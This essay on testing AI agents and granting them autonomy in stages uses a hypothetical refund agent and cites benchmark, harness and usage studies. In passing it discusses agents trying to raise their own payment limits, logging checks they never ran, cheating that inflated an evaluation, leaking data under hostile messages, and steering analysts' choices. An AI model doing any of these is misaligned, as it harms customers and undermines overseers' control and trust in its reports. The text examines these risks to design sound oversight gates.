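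The refund agent's trial could have the same weakness if it used simple claims and a low cap. If the firm later raises the cap so the agent can work through complicated disputes, the agent can also spend longer on anything else its tools permit.

### A weak harness

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a harness that saves the agent's progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never finishes in a simpler harness. The organization ARC Prize found a large effect of this kind in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores a model by how efficiently it plays compared with people.

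In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on the same day, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
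|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, scores in the two harnesses differed by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Spending can't explain these gaps, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

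OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

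Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but part of the apparent improvement came from the software around the model.

For the refund firm, a routine change such as letting the agent keep its reasoning from one step to the next could affect what the agent can do as much as a new model would. If the trial's harness lacked that feature, the agent's failures in the trial are weak evidence about what it could do once the feature is added.

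### Poor prompts and no task-specific training

A model can fail because it misreads an ambiguous instruction, produces an answer in the wrong format or refuses a task it could do. Evaluators can revise the prompt and try again, but if they keep revising it on the same tasks, it may work only on those tasks.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends separating the tasks into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, then, as a rule of thumb, revise prompts and settings on about 70–80% of the set and save the other 20–30% for the final measurement. With 500 old disputed claims, the refund firm would adjust its prompt on 350 to 400 and measure the result on the rest. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of models, but it describes many of the same practices as suitable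 for agents.

Evaluators also need to record the settings they tried and abandoned, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a low score followed a serious attempt at elicitation or one hurried prompt. AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones.

The best settings for a model can depend on how many tries it gets. Chen and colleagues found that one version of Codex did best with little randomness when it had a single try, and with much more when it had 100. More randomness makes each try less reliable, but over many tries it increases the chance that at least one is right. An evaluator who uses the single-try setting to look for a rare, dangerous ability may therefore miss it.

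Further training can have a much larger effect than a new prompt. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. After training on 159 gigabytes of code, a model of the same size solved 28.8%, and additional training on standalone functions, the kind of program the test required, raised that to 37.7%. The first stage must have taught the model a lot, so not all of the gain was hidden capability. The second stage is closer to elicitation, since the model could already program.

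A firm may reasonably test a model without training it further if neither the firm nor its customers can train it. The firm should then say that its results apply to the model without further training, and test again when the vendor releases a newly trained version.

### Budgets and attempts in the Erdős problems

A larger budget and repeated attempts can both reveal capability, as tests on a set of mathematical problems show. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

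Adamczewski and Bloom then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different configurations. Across all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut off all of them. Even with a larger budget, a single attempt at each problem could easily have missed both 548 and 571, because Astra solved each of them in only one of three attempts.

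An accounting error in the original run shows the effect of a larger budget. The harness charged Astra at the price of a cheaper model, so unsuccessful attempts actually spent about $550. Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the result because it was over the $300 limit. The run produced two solutions at $300 and three at the larger budget. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the harness also showed Astra the wrong remaining budget.

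Astra's unsuccessful attempts are only weak evidence that it cannot solve a particular conjecture. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate across those conjectures was probably below 1.7%. But it made only about three attempts on a typical conjecture, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% on that conjecture.

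Requiring a formal proof could also hide mathematical ability, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside the benchmark. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

Elicitation cost more than $220,000 across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The additional attempts varied in both budget and configuration, so they can't show how much each change contributed. The results also quickly became outdated as a guide to what AI can do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. Those solutions don't show that the tested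 version of Astra could have found them.

### Whether elicitation measures the agent or the evaluator

One objection is that elicitation without limits measures the evaluator's effort and reveals little about the agent a firm will deploy. If each try has any chance of success, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. An agent that succeeds once in a million tries on average has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three million. A firm that refused to extend autonomy because of anything experts could eventually make the agent do might never extend it.

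The objection is convincing for questions of reliability. A firm that wants to know how many claims the refund agent handles correctly should test the version it will use, with one attempt per claim and the normal budget. NAAIMES likewise says that elicitation need not aim for the upper limit of capability and should suit what the evaluator wants to measure. OpenAI suggests testing with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

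Evaluators also have good reasons to hold conditions fixed when comparing models. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one set of cyber tests, although it knows the cap understates capability, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, one to compare models under the same conditions and the other to measure a model with the features its provider designed for it.

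The objection is weaker when assessing danger, because normal use can involve far more attempts than an evaluator would make. Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting around its payment limit in each case. It would probably never do so in a trial of 250 cases, but the chance that it would do so at least once in a month of 10,000 cases is above 99.99%.

Most of the gains described here also required no unusual skill. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and applied them in the same way to every model. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already standard in OpenAI's own products. A firm might adopt either improvement without thinking of it as a change in the agent's capability.

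Deliberate attackers can do more, so a test of whether safeguards will stop them should allow for their resources. AISI and Irregular do this using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It first falls as the budget per attempt increases, because more attempts succeed, then rises once most of the extra spending goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success is a reasonable choice for an evaluator, and that lowest cost is a rough estimate of what an attacker would need to spend.

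Few fraudsters will bother if obtaining one $10,000 bad refund costs $40,000 in failed attempts, but many will if it costs $400. The estimated cost per refund would be too high if a successful story worked repeatedly, since the fraudster would pay to find it only once. It would also be little help in predicting attacks by someone who wanted to damage the firm and didn't need to make a profit.

### What a failed attempt proves

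A genuine success proves that the agent can do the task under at least one set of conditions. Evaluators have to rule out cheating, though. According to OpenAI, cheating inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about six hours to 13 hours.

A failure proves only that the agent did not succeed on that attempt, under those conditions. The formula that gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean trial also gives an upper bound on the success rate after a trial with no successes. That bound is 95% after one failed attempt, 26% after ten independent ones and 1% after 299. It applies only to the harness, prompts, tools and budget used in the test.

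"The agent cannot change its payment limit" is therefore too strong a conclusion from any number of failed attempts. A defensible version would be:

*In 300 independent attempts with the live harness and tools, the recorded prompts, no further training and up to 5 million tokens per attempt, the agent never changed its payment limit. At 95% confidence, it succeeds in less than 1% of such attempts.*

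The firm should also report whether performance was still improving at the token cap. If every attempt failed, it can look at easier tasks that need similar skills. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the success rate at half the budget from the rate at the full budget, then divide the difference by log10(2), or about 0.30. The result is the gain expected from a tenfold increase in tokens if the trend continues. They treat a gain below one percentage point as weak growth. Suppose the refund agent completes 10% of the easier tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 13% with 5 million. The expected gain is about 10 percentage points, so 5 million tokens is too small a budget to show that the agent is unable to do the harder tasks in general.

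Performance that has stopped improving with one method might still improve with another. HealthBench scores barely changed when models had more tokens, but they rose when models could submit several answers. Like the failure rate, a claim that an agent can't do a task does not automatically apply after the agent changes, and raising the token cap counts as a change.

Finally, the upper bound on the agent's success rate has to be low enough for the number of opportunities it will have. If the refund agent tried to change its limit in each of 10,000 cases a month, a success rate just below 1% would let it succeed almost 100 times a month. To keep the chance of even one success in a month below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 195,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 584,000 attempts, all of them failures. It would be far easier to have the payment system reject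 any change to the limit that comes from the agent, and then test that control.

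## How much exploration is enough

A trial uses time and money that the firm could spend acting on what it already knows. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and each coin gives a chance of winning and some information about one machine. Playing the machine with the best record is *exploitation*, and trying another to learn about it is *exploration*. A gambler who only exploits may never find the best machine, while one who only explores keeps putting coins into bad ones. For the refund firm, having staff do a task is like playing a machine with a known payout, and giving the task to the agent is like playing one it has hardly tried.

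### The value of a further trial

More trials are worth paying for only if the results could change a later decision. Suppose the firm tries the refund agent on a new, low-stakes task, summarizing disputed claims for the staff who decide them. A good summary saves $5 of staff time and a bad one wastes $5, so the agent is worth using if it succeeds more than half the time. It succeeds in one of its first three tries. Under a uniform prior, its expected success rate is then 40%, and the firm would lose an average of $1 on each further summary.

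Although the results so far favor dropping the agent, there is still a 31% chance that its true success rate is above one half. Even a success on a fourth try would raise the expected rate only to 50%, so a manager who considered one try at a time would stop here. Ten more tries would cost $10 on average and have a 28% chance of raising the expected rate above one half, in which case the firm would keep the agent. Averaged over all possible results, the option to keep it is worth about 31 cents for every later summary. The ten tries therefore pay for themselves if the firm needs at least 33 summaries afterward, and they are worth about $308 if it needs 1,000.

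One family of bandit algorithms always chooses the option with the highest plausible payout. One success in three tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 86%, so such an algorithm would probably give the agent another chance. A gate for paying refunds instead uses the highest plausible failure rate. The first approach suits summaries, where a mistake costs $5, and the second suits refunds, where a mistake costs $10,000.

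### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold. People stop trying an option after early bad results, so they never discover when those results were just bad luck. If the early results are lucky instead, they keep using the option and soon learn its true value. Individuals and organizations can therefore seem averse to risk or resistant to change only because they repeat what has worked.

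Suppose the firm gives an agent three tries at a task and drops it if at least two fail. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time has a 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% chance of being dropped. If the firm runs each surviving agent for 100 cases in total, the average success rate in its records is too low for good and bad agents alike:

| True success rate | Chance of being dropped | Average recorded success rate |
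|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 75% |
| 60% | 35% | 49% |
| 30% | 78% | 21% |

When the firm drops agents whose true success rate is 80%, their recorded rate averages only 31%, and the firm collects no new data that could correct it. The firm keeps an agent with a true rate of 30% in 22% of trials, but the next 97 cases show that its rate is low.

The same bias arises when a firm gives a disappointing agent fewer cases without dropping it, and it lasts until the firm has collected much more data. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who observes two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they don't. Ten new results dilute a lucky start much more than one new result dilutes an unlucky one. As a result, the mean of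 learners' final averages is −0.14 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

Better statistics solve only part of the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners are right on average, but in a standard case most still underestimate the option. The bias reverses if people take larger samples after a bad start, as a team might when it wants a favorite agent to recover. The evidence he cites comes from experiments with people and from executives' financial decisions, not from firms that use AI agents.

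In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi quotes a developer who first thought GPT-5.4 vastly superior to Claude Opus 4.6 because it did better on his logic tests. The developer later explained why he had underestimated Opus. A firm that had canceled its Claude subscription after the same comparison would have had no reason to change its mind.

Dropping an agent can also destroy information. In a model from *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), each acceptance makes the information for later decisions more precise, while a rejection returns that precision to a baseline. After dropping its agent, the refund firm might lose the employees who had learned how to instruct it, and would then have to start almost from nothing if it tried again.

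If the firm waits for ten tries and drops the agent only if at least six fail, the chance of dropping the 80% agent falls from 10% to 0.6%, and the chance of dropping the 60% agent falls from 35% to 17%. Giving rejected agents a second set of three tries takes fewer tries and reduces those chances to 1% for the 80% agent and 12% for the 60% agent. But it also raises the chance of keeping the 30% agent from 22% to 39%. The firm can accept that for summaries, where it will notice the mistake after a few more bad ones, but for payments, each failure before it notices could cost $10,000.

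### How practice changes the results

The calculations above assume a fixed success rate, but users learn what to ask for and developers improve the harness. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time while staff are learning to use it and 80% of the time afterwards. Its chance of failing at least two of the first three tries is 50%, compared with about 10% for three tries at the later rate.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28–33% of the time when the user seemed to have intermediate or greater expertise. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and five per instruction from a novice. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code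 written, compared with 5–7% of other users. Novices thus had the worst early results and were the most likely to stop before they could learn more.

These figures measure knowledge of the task, not practice with Claude, so they are only indirect evidence that users improve. Success rates rose over the seven months, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, but the models and the mix of tasks also changed. Anthropic used a model to judge success from transcripts and could not observe whether anyone used the code. For the summarizing task, the firm could separate the effect of practice from improvements in the agent by having experienced staff and newcomers work with the same version of the agent.

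### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

The main measure in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The changes were in the longest turns and in how users supervised them:

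| Measure | Earlier period or newer users | Later period or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length at the 99.9th percentile | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

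From August to December, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it also doubled. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

People were also less involved in difficult work. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude ended some of its turns to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

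Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, has three premises:

1. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, is far longer than even the longest Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes.
2. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than capability had been limiting them.
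3. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded more often on hard tasks while staff intervened less.

The comparison with METR provides the least support, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic measures how long Claude works. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers nearly five hours of human work and the gap disappears. A short turn may also mean that Claude finished the job or stopped to ask a question, so turn length doesn't directly measure how much autonomy users allow.

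Smooth growth is better evidence because it is consistent with users gradually learning to trust the agent. But it is also consistent with a changing mix of users, more ambitious projects, frequent product updates, or people switching to new models at different times. The decline after mid-January shows that the measure can fall without any model becoming less capable.

The figures from Anthropic's own staff come closest to testing whether more autonomy works. But these staff are unusually skilled users of their own product, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and newer models may explain much of the improvement. Fewer interventions can also mean less scrutiny. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts made four choices between defensible methods while working with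 Claude Code. A coin toss decided which method Claude would argue for, and the analysts chose that method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened Claude's preferences, and analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors. Even so, people can go along with an agent's choices for reasons unrelated to the quality of those choices.

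Experienced users are also a self-selected group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically, and that 80% of them keep using the product but only 30% of the others do. Of the 400 who remain, 160 approve automatically, so the share doubles from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed their behavior. Users who had a bad start and left are missing from the later figures, just as dropped agents are missing from a firm's later data.

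*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they were still paying attention. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had all the help they needed, so an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake.

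All this evidence comes from a company that benefits if customers use its agents more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their analyses address. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, although Anthropic still collected the data.

Healthcare has a similar gap between claims and use, but possibly for a different reason. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of agentic AI, participants reported that deployed systems worked as tightly constrained assistants, while vendors described them as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning. The paper concludes that high accuracy on autonomous diagnosis is little evidence that a system is ready for use if it will always work under a clinician. A gap between test scores and permissions could mean the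 permissions are too narrow or the tests measure the wrong thing.

Anthropic's claim is plausible for coding, where users can test the output and usually undo mistakes. But the study doesn't show that giving agents more autonomy would improve results. A much more direct test would randomly assign similar sessions to different levels of approval, then compare the quality of the work and any harm.

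### What has changed since the study

Automatic approval is no longer a good measure of users' trust. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Before these changes, as of June, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

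Anthropic's own use of agents has also expanded. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic described none of the measured work as fully autonomous. The agents could do a great deal without human approval, but an automatic screen checked every action beforehand. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions that month, or about one in 47,000.

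### Missed benefits and unseen dangers

The overhang argument is about the benefits a firm loses by supervising too closely. At Anthropic, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply, according to Inc. Russia. This suggests that human attention was a bottleneck. It doesn't mean the company lost 80% of the possible benefit, since an idle agent costs little and some replies may have prevented bad work.

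To measure missed benefits, the refund firm should use ordinary cases, its normal budget and the staff who would work with the agent. It should include tasks from which it withdrew earlier versions of the agent, because it wants to know the average result. It can stop testing once it has enough data to decide, then test again when a new model or harness gives it reason to expect different results.

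Dangers that ordinary trials are likely to miss need separate tests. Suppose hostile messages can make the agent reveal customer data, but they are so rare that this happens in only one ordinary case in 20,000. A trial of 6,000 ordinary cases would have a 26% chance of including such a leak, and the leak would harm a real customer. If one hostile message in 50 succeeds, testers who send the agent 150 of them, using invented customer records, have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak without harming anyone.

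Tests for danger also need to give the agent the permissions it would have after the extension, and more attempts or larger budgets than normal work needs. Continued use corrects an overestimate of an agent's quality only when failures are frequent, visible and tolerable. If the failure is a rare disaster, the overestimate may go uncorrected until the disaster happens, so average savings alone are not enough to judge the value of a further trial.

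### Exploring at bounded risk

A firm can limit what it risks while it learns, but each method hides something:

| Method | What the firm can learn | What limits the loss | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | What the agent would decide on real cases | The agent's decisions have no effect | How customers and other systems respond |
| Reversible actions | What happens after real decisions | The firm can undo mistakes it notices in time | How the agent handles irreversible powers |
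| Small limits | What happens with real payments | A cap on total spending | Large claims and fraud that a small cap doesn't attract |
| Isolated environments | What the agent could do with dangerous powers | Money, accounts and data are fake | How often harm would occur in ordinary work |

Shadow running works well for correcting the hot stove effect, since the firm can keep testing an agent it has rejected while staff do the real work. *READY or Not* shows that a firm can also compare many oversight policies on the same saved runs if a person only accepts or takes over the agent's finished work. With 6,000 saved refund proposals, the firm could compare reviewing all claims above $200 with reviewing only disputed ones, then check the chosen rule on cases it had set aside. This doesn't work if a person intervenes halfway through a case, because the intervention would change the agent's later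 steps.

Actions with real effects show what shadow running can't, such as whether customers accept the agent's decision or appeal it. Store credit is safer than a bank transfer for this purpose, but the firm can reverse it only until the customer spends it, so the firm has to find mistakes before then.

Limits meant to keep losses small have to cover total losses as well as individual actions. A cap of $50 per refund still allows $500,000 in losses over 10,000 cases a month, while an additional cap of $1,000 a day limits them to about $30,000. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organizations, uses an operating envelope that sets limits on resources and duration, along with conditions for escalating a case or revoking permission. Before authorizing the envelope, an organization has to consider simultaneous actions, the order of actions and the total exposure. It may also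 authorize less than it could technically support so that it can learn from a small deployment.

Isolated environments are the best place to look for serious dangers, provided the isolation holds. They take work to maintain because, as Anthropic notes, each new capability needs configuring. For the refund agent, the firm would have to build a fake payment system and fake customer accounts that behave enough like the real ones. If the fake payment system always rejects a changed limit but the real one would accept it, the firm will have tested only the safer system.

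## How staged deployment works

*Staged deployment* means extending an agent's autonomy in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. The refund firm does not have to choose between reviewing every refund and reviewing none. It can move the agent through four stages:

1. The agent proposes a refund, and an employee decides the case and makes the payment.
2. The agent makes the payment after an employee approves it.
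3. The agent pays without asking, and an employee reviews every case afterwards.
4. The agent pays without asking, and employees review a sample of cases.

### What each stage can show

While the agent only proposes decisions, an employee can decide each case before seeing the proposal, and the firm can compare the two. This gives the cleanest measure of the agent's raw failure rate. But the agent doesn't use the payment system at this stage, so the firm learns nothing about mistakes in carrying out a correct decision, such as paying twice when the system responds slowly.

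Requiring approval before payment exposes those mistakes, but the firm loses the employee's independent answer, because the employee starts from the agent's proposal and may just accept it. The record then depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the firm has to measure by planting cases with known errors.

Review after payment is the first stage that shows how quickly the firm notices a bad refund and how much of the money it recovers. A firm that skipped this stage to save money would start sampling without knowing how much a bad refund costs once it has been paid. The stage looks like poor value compared with review before payment, since it still costs $5 a case but can only recover money that has already gone. If the firm recovers half, review after payment covers its cost only when the agent fails more often than once in 800 cases, compared with once in 1,600 for review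 before payment.

Sampling saves the most money but loses the most evidence. The table assumes 10,000 cases a month and reviewers who catch 80% of the bad refunds they see.

| Share of cases reviewed | Review cost per month | Time to review 6,000 cases | Average number of bad refunds paid by the time review finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | 18 days | 1.25 |
| 25% | $12,500 | 2.4 months | 5 |
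| 10% | $5,000 | 6 months | 12.5 |
| 1% | $500 | 5 years | 125 |

The last column is 1 / (share reviewed × catch rate), so it doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate. If each bad refund is $10,000, a firm that reviews a 10% sample will have paid about $125,000 in bad refunds by the time reviewers find the first one. With a 1% sample, it will have paid about $1.25 million. Complaints and fraud checks might reveal a problem sooner, but the firm can't count on them.

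The firm can concentrate its reviews on large or disputed claims, but it also has to review a random sample of the rest. If reviewers see only the cases that look suspicious, a bad refund that looks normal will never enter the record.

### The parts of a gate

"Promote the agent once it has proved reliable" leaves out almost everything a firm needs to decide. A complete gate specifies the scope of the new permission, the metric, the sample size, the required confidence, the failures that block promotion whatever the average, an expiry date and the triggers for demotion. For the refund agent's move from full review after payment to a 10% sample, the firm could write:

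| Part of the gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Undisputed claims, paid one at a time in store credit, under a daily limit on total payments. Employees still review every disputed claim. |
| Metric | The share of the agent's decisions, before any correction, that pay money the customer was not owed. The agent must also decide at least 90% of claims in scope itself and wrongly refuse no larger a share than employees do. |
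| Sample size | The next 14,800 claims the agent decides, with at most two bad refunds found. Reviewers must also catch at least 40 of 50 planted bad refunds. |
| Confidence | 95% that reviewers catch more than 68% of bad refunds, and 95% that the agent's failure rate is then below 1 in 1,600. Together, at least 90%. |
| Blocking failures | Any attempt to change its own permissions, payment to someone other than the claimant, disclosure of another customer's data, or record of a check it did not run. |
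| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, prompt, tools or harness. |
| Demotion | Two bad refunds in a month's sample return the agent to full review. One blocking failure returns it to approval before payment. |

Without the metric's two extra conditions, an agent could pass by referring every hard claim to a person or by refusing refunds that customers were owed.

Allowing two bad refunds makes a good agent more likely to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.02% passes this gate about 58% of the time if reviewers catch 80% of its failures. If no failures were allowed, the trial would be half as long, but the same agent would pass only about a third of the time. An agent that fails the gate needs more evidence on a retry.

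Even if reviewers notice every blocking failure, 14,800 cases without one show only that such failures happen less than about once in 4,900 cases, or twice a month. The trial therefore can't rule out that the agent will try to change its own permissions. If the agent tries even once, no number of correct refunds makes up for that.

The limit stays at 1 in 1,600 even though review after payment recovers some of the money, because the share recovered could fall once fraudsters learn to spend the credit quickly. After six months, the firm has reviewed about 6,000 new cases from the 10% sample. If all of them are clean, that is close to the number it needs to renew the permission.

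### Demotion

A demotion trigger can also demote a good agent or miss a bad one. If the trigger is two detected bad refunds in a monthly sample of 1,000 cases, an agent with a failure rate of 0.02% would set it off only about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would do so 91% of the time. But by the time reviewers find the second bad refund, the worse agent will have paid 25 on average. Demoting after the first would halve that loss, but the firm would then demote a good agent about every six months.

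Demotion should need less evidence than promotion, because too much review does less harm than too little. The firm also needs enough reviewers to carry it out. Going from reviewing a 10% sample of claims to reviewing all of them takes ten times as many reviewer hours, and a firm that has reassigned its reviewers can't get them back immediately. It can decide beforehand to hold claims until a reviewer is free, which delays customers but stops the losses.

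Demoting an agent may also fail to stop refunds it has already approved and queued. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every action authorized under it. If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and its limit drops before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the order. In a simulated trading system, a local gateway rejected such outdated orders. The same protection for payments through an outside bank would depend on the bank's system, which Shajari did not test.

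### Three published proposals

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) propose five autonomy levels for coding agents. At the first level, the agent only suggests code. At the second, it edits files with approval. At the third, it works without approval of each step and hands back the result. At the fourth, it runs several sessions that build on each other, and at the fifth, it merges and deploys code unattended. Each level requires specific evidence, and an agent loses its level automatically if a metric crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

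Khan and Kumar, two engineers at Intel, measured some of these metrics on 45 sessions by one developer using one coding product. Of the 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing files, 42% had a check between the last edit and the claim of completion. Their proposed target for running several sessions autonomously is 95%. An agent would need a check on at least 59 completed tasks in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. They haven't tested whether agents that pass their proposed gates cause fewer problems.

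Khan and Kumar's data also show how much a gate depends on the software used to measure the agent's behavior. As they improved the software that recognized checks, the share of editing episodes that seemed to end without one fell from 42.1% to 25.1%, although the sessions were the same. After correcting for remaining errors, they estimate 23.4%, with an interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. A company could therefore make its agent appear much safer just by changing how it counts checks. The prototype also can't tell whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. Khan and Kumar say this has to change before anyone uses the gates to let an agent hand back work without step-by-step approval, or to give it more autonomy than that.

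Shajari replaces the ladder with separate dimensions, including permitted actions, value limits, delegation and human approval. New evidence can widen an agent's autonomy on one dimension without changing the others, but never beyond a ceiling set by the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for. A trading agent that loses some of its supporting evidence might still be allowed to analyze and recommend trades but not to execute them. Two principals can reach different decisions from the same evidence because each applies its own policy.

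This suits the refund agent better than a single level, but Shajari leaves the amount of evidence needed for each dimension to policy. In Shajari's experiments, authority shrinks when evidence stops applying and recovers when suitable evidence returns. The experiments do not test giving the agent authority it has never had, which is harder because there is no earlier record at that level.

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, gives companies simpler advice. An agent should first suggest actions, then act with approval, and finally run alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each move, the company should set an explicit threshold for accuracy or success that the agent must meet over enough cases. GitLab also recommends tracking how often the agent hands work back and asking whether the people who rely on it are comfortable. Its example is a company whose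 first AI code reviewer was so noisy that engineers stopped trusting it. The company tried other review tools with a few teams, expanded their use after they found bugs that people had missed, and later let an agent attempt fixes, which a person then checked.

| Part of the gate | Khan and Kumar | Shajari | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One class of coding task | Separate limits for each dimension | One step in a workflow |
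| Metric | Share of claims with proof, leaked credentials and others | Set by policy | Acceptance or success rate |
| Sample size and confidence | Not specified | Set by policy | "Enough instances" |
| Blocking failures | Any leaked credential | Set by policy | Not specified |
| Expiry | Retesting after upgrades | When evidence no longer applies | Not specified |
| Demotion | Automatic | Automatic, including queued actions | Not specified |

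None of the three gives a number of cases, though public schemes in Utah and California do set numerical thresholds.

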